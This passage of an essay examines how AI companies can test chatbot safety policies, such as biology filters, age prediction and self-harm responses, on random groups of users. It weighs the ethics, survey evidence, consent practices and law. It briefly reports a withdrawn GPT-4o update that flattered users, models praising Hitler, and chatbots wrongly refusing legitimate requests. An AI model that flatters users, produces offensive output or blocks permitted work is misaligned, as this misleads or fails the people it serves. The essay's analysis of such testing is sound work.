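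Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, since a list of what the classifier misses would help attackers. An overall recall figure, or an upper limit on the extra missed harm, would reveal much less. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which suggests it was satisfied with them but doesn't show how often the classifier misses harm.

OpenAI uses age prediction to decide which ChatGPT users get its stricter rules for under-18s. Before the planned launch of an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content, the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were placed under the teenage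 restrictions after OpenAI released age prediction worldwide, but the complaints can't be used to estimate how many. Without both error rates, nobody outside OpenAI can judge where to set the threshold for treating a user as a minor.

### The releases that nobody writes about

A single case is enough to prove that testing can fail. An update to GPT-4o passed offline evaluations and a live A/B test but was still bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Weeks of testing on the Claude Code prompt missed a problem that a broader evaluation would have found.

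Cases like these can't show how often testing works, because the public rarely hears when an offline test stops a dangerous candidate or when a candidate passes and causes no trouble. The published cases come mostly from the small group of candidates that passed and then failed visibly.

Even a complete list of one product's releases would not establish how often updates fail. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the one it withdrew was among them and the other four were sound, the failure rate was one in five, but with only five releases, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The other four may also have had faults that nobody noticed.

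The failures that become public tend to be the ones users can see. People quickly post screenshots of flattery, praise for Hitler or a refused biology question, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon keeps quiet. The public record therefore probably overrepresents wrongful blocks and offensive answers and underrepresents the most serious missed harms.

A company can measure how well its testing works only if it records every candidate policy it tests, including those it rejects, and writes down what it expects to happen before each release. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered for GPT-5.4 are the closest published example, but they cover only one release and don't include wrongful refusals. Rejected candidates are harder to assess because they never reach users. A company could try some of the low-risk ones on a small random share of users to learn whether its tests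 reject policies that would have been better than the current one.

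## Whether it is right to give users different safeguards

A company that tries a rejected policy on a random share of users gives them safeguards it believes to be worse. In most randomised live tests, the company doesn't know which policy is better, but it knows that one group may be less protected than the other. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on what the company would have done without the test and on who could get hurt.

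### The A/B illusion

The main argument for testing is that the usual alternative, giving everyone an untested policy, is also a trial. It exposes more people to the policy's faults, and the company learns less because it has no comparison group. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, uses the term "A/B illusion" for judging a company more harshly when it randomly assigns users to one of two policies than when it gives everyone one of them untested.

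*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the education company Pearson. Its teaching software had never encouraged students as they worked, and apparently nobody had complained. Pearson then randomly assigned schools to versions with and without encouraging messages, and critics condemned it for experimenting on students. The students without encouragement attempted more problems, so a company that simply assumed that encouragement helps might have given everyone the worse version.

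The same reasoning applies to safeguards. In the million-request example, promoting the candidate untested adds 20 missed harms per million requests for as long as it stays in force. Testing it on 1% of traffic adds 0.2 per million and may give the company a reason not to promote it. The phrase "test subjects" in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026) would fit the customers of any company that changes a product without knowing the effects.

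But the argument holds only if the company would otherwise promote the candidate. If it would otherwise keep the current policy, the test creates a risk that nobody would have faced. In the random release described earlier, for example, the system answers about 90 harmful requests that the current policy would have stopped. Meyer's argument also doesn't justify testing a policy that would be wrong to impose on everyone.

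### People who get weaker protection

According to a sealed document first reported by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), the social media company kept a safety change from 10% of its US users to measure the effect on engagement. That group was about 15 million people, including a teenager who died. The death alone doesn't show that the change would have made a difference, but TikTok had a safety fix ready and chose which users wouldn't get it.

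A New York lawsuit alleges that TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that didn't work, in experiments that measured engagement and advertising revenue, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (October 2026). TikTok disputes the allegations. RedUSERS's *TikTok habría experimentado con la seguridad de sus usuarios* (2026) reports that one of these features was supposed to clear a user's recommendations, and that TikTok also allegedly switched off other safety features at random to see how they affected revenue.

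If the allegations are true, Meyer's argument doesn't excuse these tests. A safety button that does nothing would be wrong even if everyone had it, because it deceives people about their protection. An experiment that measures revenue can't show which version keeps children safer, so it doesn't produce the knowledge that might justify the risk.

A harder objection is that users can't consent on behalf of other people the test may harm. Someone whose hospital is hit by a cyberattack may never have used the chatbot that helped the attacker or agreed to its terms. However, outsiders haven't agreed to the current policy or to an untested rollout either, so their lack of consent can't by itself make a random test worse than those alternatives. It matters most when the company deliberately lowers their protection below its present level to learn something. They bear the risk of the experiment,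 while most of the benefit goes to users who get fewer wrongful blocks.

### Equipoise

Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. If nobody knows, a patient gives up nothing by letting chance decide. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the expert community needs to be uncertain, not each doctor. A doctor who leans towards one treatment can still enrol patients in a trial as long as informed colleagues disagree.

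The idea transfers imperfectly to safety policies, because the benefits and risks often fall on different people. People who might suffer from misuse can only lose from a candidate that just loosens the current policy, even if the size of the loss is uncertain, and legitimate users can only lose from one that just tightens it. The company may be unsure whether one group's gain is worth the other's loss, but that means weighing some people's interests against others', whereas in most medical trials the same patient stands to gain or lose.

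Suppose the current self-harm policy gives a helpline number and ends the conversation whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts. A proposed looser policy also gives the number, but continues the conversation and asks whether the user is in immediate danger. Experts could reasonably disagree about which is better, because ending the conversation may make the user feel rejected, while continuing it may delay their call for help. The same user bears both the benefit and the risk, so the situation is close to medical equipoise. A small test could be defensible if clinicians oversee it and someone can intervene quickly.

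Suppose the candidate policy also answers questions about lethal doses when the user claims to be writing a novel. Some novelists would benefit, but no serious group of experts thinks a suicidal person is better off with the answer. The company should separate the two changes, test the longer conversation and keep the existing rule on methods.

Testing a tighter filter for biology questions on only some users is riskier than tightening it for everyone at once, even though the users who keep the current policy face the same rules as before. An attacker who lands in the group with the old filter endangers the whole public, including people whose own accounts have the new one. If the tighter filter would stop one serious step towards a biological weapon a year, a month-long test that leaves half of users on the old filter has about a 4% chance of letting that step through. This is a large risk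 to take for an estimate of wrongful blocks, when the company could get most of that information from a shadow run.

If a company knows of a working bypass with grave consequences, it should close the bypass for everyone and measure the wrongful blocks afterwards. But if a new filter mainly stops textbook biology questions, delaying it endangers almost nobody, and a test could spare students and researchers a needless restriction. The biologists in such a test bear most of the burden themselves, so their consent means more than it would in a test that loosened the filter.

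### When early results favour one policy

If equipoise means one person's uncertainty about which treatment is better, the first result can end it. Freedman's version lasts until the evidence would settle the disagreement among experts, so a trial can continue while one treatment is slightly ahead. The size of the lead allowed should depend on the harm involved.

Suppose a test with equal groups has found ten serious misses, eight of them under the candidate. An exact test gives p ≈ 0.11, and the betting score described earlier would be about 3.4, far below the 20 needed to conclude that the candidate is worse. Yet someone who started with no opinion should now think the candidate is about 97% likely to be worse. If the misses are crude jokes, the company can reasonably continue. But if they are answers that encouraged suicide, few clinicians would agree to assign another patient to the candidate,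 and falling short of the statistical threshold doesn't justify continuing.

In a live test, a fall in wrongful blocks usually becomes clear long before a rise in missed harm. Early results can therefore show that the company is wrongly blocking more people in the control group than it needs to. Promoting the candidate policy then would help those people, but it would expose outsiders to a risk that nobody has measured. This is another reason to estimate missed harm beforehand by running both policies on the same requests. The live test can then be short, so fewer people stay under a policy that already looks worse for them.

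In many medical trials, an independent monitoring board sees the interim results and can end the trial, while the people running it don't know which treatment is doing better. A company could do the same, because the team that built the new policy has an interest in its success and may find reasons to wait for more data when the early results are bad.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to learn whether emotions spread online. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The study caused an outcry when Facebook and its academic partners published it in June 2014.

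Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview with the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, reports that editorials accused companies of treating customers as guinea pigs, and that several companies stopped working with academics on experiments. Simonsohn thinks people disliked what Facebook did to users' feeds and would have disliked it even more if Facebook had done it to everyone. Meyer instead used the case to argue that people hold experiments to a stricter standard. Simonsohn's explanation implies that a company can avoid a backlash by testing only acceptable policies, whereas under Meyer's even a harmless test may cause one.

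### What surveys show

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections by giving doctors a safety checklist. Printing it on all the doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, and putting it on posters in all the treatment rooms scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other, to see which worked better, scored 2.74. Tests also scored lower, though by smaller margins, in six of seven scenarios outside hospital care, all except a test of basic income policies.

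When researchers sorted participants' comments in four of the studies, about 18% of those who read about a test complained that the people in it had not agreed to it or been told about it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone did, although none of the descriptions mentioned consent. Health professionals reacted much as the general public did.

In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) reached the opposite conclusion from six studies of company policies. When participants found every policy acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or unequal outcomes. When they found one policy unacceptable, they objected to the experiment too, but less than to the policy itself.

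In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) also criticised the comparison that Meyer and colleagues had made. They imagine a test of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't have dairy and a different 30% can't have peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert but 60% will object to a test of both, even though nobody dislikes experiments. The fair comparison is therefore between each person's rating of the test and their rating of the policy they like less.

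Participants in the 2019 studies had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired people statistically to estimate how each person would rate the policy they liked less. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the tests and 3.44 for the less-liked policies, which showed no sign of aversion to experiments. They set aside the hospital checklist and a comparison of blood pressure drugs because they thought the descriptions presented those experiments unfairly. In the checklist scenario, for example, the director knows of two life-saving measures and withholds one from each patient without giving a reason.

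Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the test, so each person's ratings could be compared directly. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test significantly lower than whichever policy they liked less. Across all five, 37% of participants rated the test below both policies, and 24% called it inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. But opinion was more divided than hostile, since another 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options.

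The exception was a scenario about how to design self-driving cars, the closest of the five to a safety policy for AI. In that scenario, the test scored 3.62 and the less-liked policy scored 3.31. Even so, 16% of participants objected only to the test.

Later replications have not ended the dispute. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies that Nina Mazar and colleagues published in 2023. An exact repeat of one original study found the same aversion, but six versions with different wording, more answer options or participants from other Western countries did not. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact repeat had confirmed the effect, and that the other six had changed too much at once to show it was fragile. For example, participants rated several hospitals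 on six questions instead of one.

In the largest follow-up, *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28–57% of participants rated the trial below both of the treatments it compared, while 6–35% rated it above both. Aversion was weakest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where it was obvious that nobody yet knew which option was better. This suggests that a company may meet less resistance to testing safeguards if it explains what it doesn't know.

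All these studies asked for opinions about somebody else's decision. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, compared opinions with choices, using a German scheme that helps poor households replace old fridges. The options included two ways of encouraging people to take part and a random test of both:

| Who was asked | Question | Share choosing the test |
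|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Which option is morally most appropriate? | 39% |
| Members of the public | Which option would you choose? | 61% |
| Members of the public | Which option do you choose for 200 real households? | 72% |
| 75 policy-makers and practitioners | Which option do you choose for 200 real households? | 67% |

Many people who have moral doubts about a test may therefore still want its results. But participants in the real-choice studies could later earn money by predicting how the households would respond, so they had a personal reason to want the data. The stakes were also low, because a badly worded letter about a fridge does little harm.

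None of these studies covered refusals by a chatbot, but together they suggest that a company should expect some objections even to a test of two harmless policies, and many more if people would reject one of the policies on its own. Simonsohn advises surveying users about each policy separately before the test. A candidate policy that gives suicidal users information about methods would presumably fail such a survey, and calling it an experiment wouldn't make it acceptable. Approval in a survey doesn't make a test right either, because the people most at risk may be a small minority of respondents.

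### Consent, notice and debriefing

Users can't easily give informed consent to every test when a product changes weekly. Keegan and Matias (2015) note in *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science* that A/B tests are so frequent and pervasive that users generally can't make an informed choice about each one. A person given 50 consent forms a year would probably stop reading them. Agreeing to broad terms of service covers every test in principle, but people learn almost nothing about a particular test that way.

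Testing safety policies adds another difficulty, because describing the test accurately helps abusers. If a company announces that half of accounts can now ask about exploit code, people may open accounts until they get one that can. This endangers others and distorts the comparison. But the reaction to Anthropic's hidden safeguard shows that complete secrecy can reduce trust in a company.

Before a test starts, a company can tell users that it compares versions of its safeguards, which protections never vary, how to opt out and who reviews the tests. It can keep the exact rules of the test from users but show them to an independent reviewer. Once the test is over, the company can describe both policies with much less danger, because the looser one either applies to everyone or is no longer in use. It should still withhold the wordings that got harmful requests through.

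Debriefing means telling people afterwards that they were part of a test. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) argues that publishing the results may not be enough, especially if subjects didn't know they were taking part, and that researchers may need to inform them directly. Under such a rule, Facebook might have had to ask for consent and check on its users' emotional wellbeing after the study. But researchers often find direct contact impractical. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes a test on Reddit in which automated accounts gave awards to users who had not given informed consent. The researchers planned to explain the test in one public post, because they thought participants were unlikely to remember the award. That is reasonable for an award, but a person who had asked for help with suicidal thoughts could be shocked to read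 in a public post that the answer was part of a test. In such a case, the company should write the message with clinicians and include an offer of support.

A chatbot company could also assign users first and ask for consent only from those assigned to the candidate policy, leaving the rest on the current one. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* surveyed the public about medical trials that do this and found generally high acceptance, though its scenarios involved a common food supplement rather than a risky treatment. The company would still have to count users who decline as part of the candidate group. If 60% accept, the measured effect shrinks to 60% of its full size, and the test needs about 2.8 times as many users.

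### Communities that test their own rules

Two experiments in the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView show how much permission can matter. In one, researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with members. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the accounts' comments, members objected to the lack of consent, the breach of the forum's rules, and accounts that posed as professionals or trauma survivors. The researchers stopped after protests from moderators, users and Reddit.

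*Thread With Caution* (2022) describes the other experiment, which tested a tool that warns people when a discussion is becoming tense. The researchers approached the moderators first. The moderators agreed, and the two groups wrote a public announcement to the members together. All participants could use the full tool for a while before the controlled phase began. Permission is not the only difference between the two studies, since a warning tool is much less objectionable than an impostor. But asking the moderators first might have exposed the problem with the AI accounts before anyone encountered them.

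CivilServant, free software that J. Nathan Matias first developed, lets communities run such tests themselves. Moderators choose a question, such as whether showing the rules at the top of a discussion reduces the number of comments they have to remove, and give a bot account the permissions it needs (Citizens and Technology Lab, *CivilServant*, 2025). The bot finds new posts, randomly assigns them to a test or control group and puts the rules on those in the test group. Researchers then analyse the results and report them to the community.

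*CivilServant* (2018), from the MIT Media Lab, examines two community-led experiments and the public discussions that followed. It reports that posting the rules prevented problems and increased engagement in the first experiment, in a community with 13.2 million subscribers. The findings influenced how moderators worked and what rules the communities adopted, and other communities and platforms repeated the tests. Public discussion also lets members argue that an experiment measured the wrong thing, which might have helped with the GPT-4o update.

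Wikipedia has gone further in asking communities before testing on them. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) describes a test of new features for beginners, which each language community joined only after reaching a consensus. The researchers didn't tell individual users about the experiment, but anyone could turn the features on or off in their settings. The public plan listed early signs of trouble to watch for in the first two weeks. Communities also volunteered for the Post Guidance test on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues avoided linking named communities to particular rules without the moderators' permission, because users normally see a rule only when they break it. A chatbot company faces a similar compromise between being open about a test and keeping the details of its rules private.

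Most chatbot users have no moderators or shared forum through which to give permission. Business customers come closest, because an administrator could agree to a test, discuss the results with staff and withdraw if they object. This arrangement suits a test of whether safeguards wrongly block requests from a laboratory or software company, but not a test of looser rules on weapons or attacks, because no customer can accept those risks on behalf of everyone else.

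### Who drops out of the data

Each way of protecting participants also changes whom, or what, the company learns about:

| Protection | What goes missing | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in testing | Everyone who doesn't volunteer | Results can be far from those for ordinary users |
| General notice with a right to opt out | People who object or distrust the company | Usually a small bias, unless many leave |
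| Independent review | Tests that the reviewers reject | No bias within a test, but less evidence about risky changes |
| Excluding minors and people in crisis | Those whom the company recognises | Results don't apply to the people who most need protection |

Opt-in testing respects users' choice best, but it also distorts the results most. Suppose 1% of all users are biologists, but 10% of volunteers are, because biologists have the most to gain from a looser filter. If the new policy cuts the biologists' rate of wrongful blocks from 5% to 1% and changes nothing for anyone else, the overall rate falls by 0.4 percentage points among volunteers but only 0.04 among all users. The company can correct for profession if it has that information, but it can't correct for intent. Some volunteers for a looser policy will want to misuse it, while others will behave better than usual because they know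 someone is watching. Meyer and colleagues also point out that people who volunteer for experiments may be more enthusiastic about research, which can make a new policy look better than it is.

A general notice keeps nearly everyone in the test, but few people read such notices, so it protects mainly those who already care. Independent review doesn't depend on users reading anything, and reviewers can also consider people outside the conversation, who aren't asked for consent. Its weakness is that the company may choose and pay the reviewers. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025), which deals with experiments on online manipulation, recommends also consulting the affected community. For a test of self-harm responses, that could mean people who have survived a suicide attempt or lost a relative to suicide.

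A company that wants to exclude minors and people in crisis from a test as a precaution has to identify them first. At the 12% error rate reported for OpenAI's age prediction, a test that excluded users classified as minors would still include 12,000 of every 100,000 minors. People in crisis are even harder to recognise, because many never mention the crisis.

The company should also base exclusions on what it knew before assigning people to groups. If it instead removes people once they mention suicide, and the candidate policy makes them more willing to talk about it, the company will remove more people from the candidate group and bias the comparison. Anyone who shows signs of crisis after assignment should get the safest available response at once, but should stay in the analysis.

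If a company tests a self-harm policy only on adults who seem well and then rolls it out to everyone, teenagers and people in crisis get a change that was never tested on them, which is the situation Meyer warns about. The company should keep the current policy for the groups it excluded until it has other evidence of how the new one affects them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on testing AI in real-world conditions, but they don't cover most changes to a chatbot's refusals. Article 60 applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and border control, and only before the system goes on the market. The company must get the national authority's approval for its testing plan, and it must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The test can normally last up to six months and can be extended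 once for the same length of time.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires informed consent before anyone takes part in a real-world test of a high-risk AI system. The company has to explain the purpose, conditions and length of the test, and people can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. A general-purpose chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses merely because it refuses some questions. A company testing a tool that ranks job applicants or sorts emergency calls could fall under both Article 61 and Article 60, which sets the rules for running such tests.

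Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In negotiations on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and the member states both backed delaying the main duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Article 60 doesn't cover ordinary refusal policies under either date. Separate rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a test that weakened protection against weapons would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

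The EU's General Data Protection Regulation matters more for replays and shadow runs. A company needs a legal basis for using people's conversations and, if it collected them for another purpose, generally has to show that the new use is compatible with that purpose. Improving safety may count as a legitimate interest if users' rights don't outweigh it. The rules are more lenient for scientific research, subject to safeguards. But information about health or sex life needs an additional justification, such as explicit consent, so a company can't assume that its legal basis for using coding questions also covers conversations about self-harm. A company often handles business customers' data on their instructions and may need their permission to reuse it.

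In the United States, the main rules on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct or support. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A private company that uses its own money to test its model's refusals is usually not covered. Facebook was not bound by the rules when it ran its experiment in 2012. Cornell University's review board decided that the university's researchers were not engaged in human subjects research, because Facebook had run the experiment and they had seen only the results. A university partner or federal funding can bring a test within the rules. Some states go further, and Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people there, whoever pays for it.

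Even where the Common Rule applies, a review board can waive consent for some low-risk studies that would be impracticable if consent were required. A test of two ways to word a refusal might qualify, but a test that loosens a self-harm filter is unlikely to count as low-risk.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, which applies whether or not a company's test counts as research. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that advertised crisis protections to all its users and secretly switched them off for a random tenth could face a claim on either ground. Mentioning "product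 experiments" in the terms of service would probably not be much of a defence, because it wouldn't tell those users that the protections were missing.
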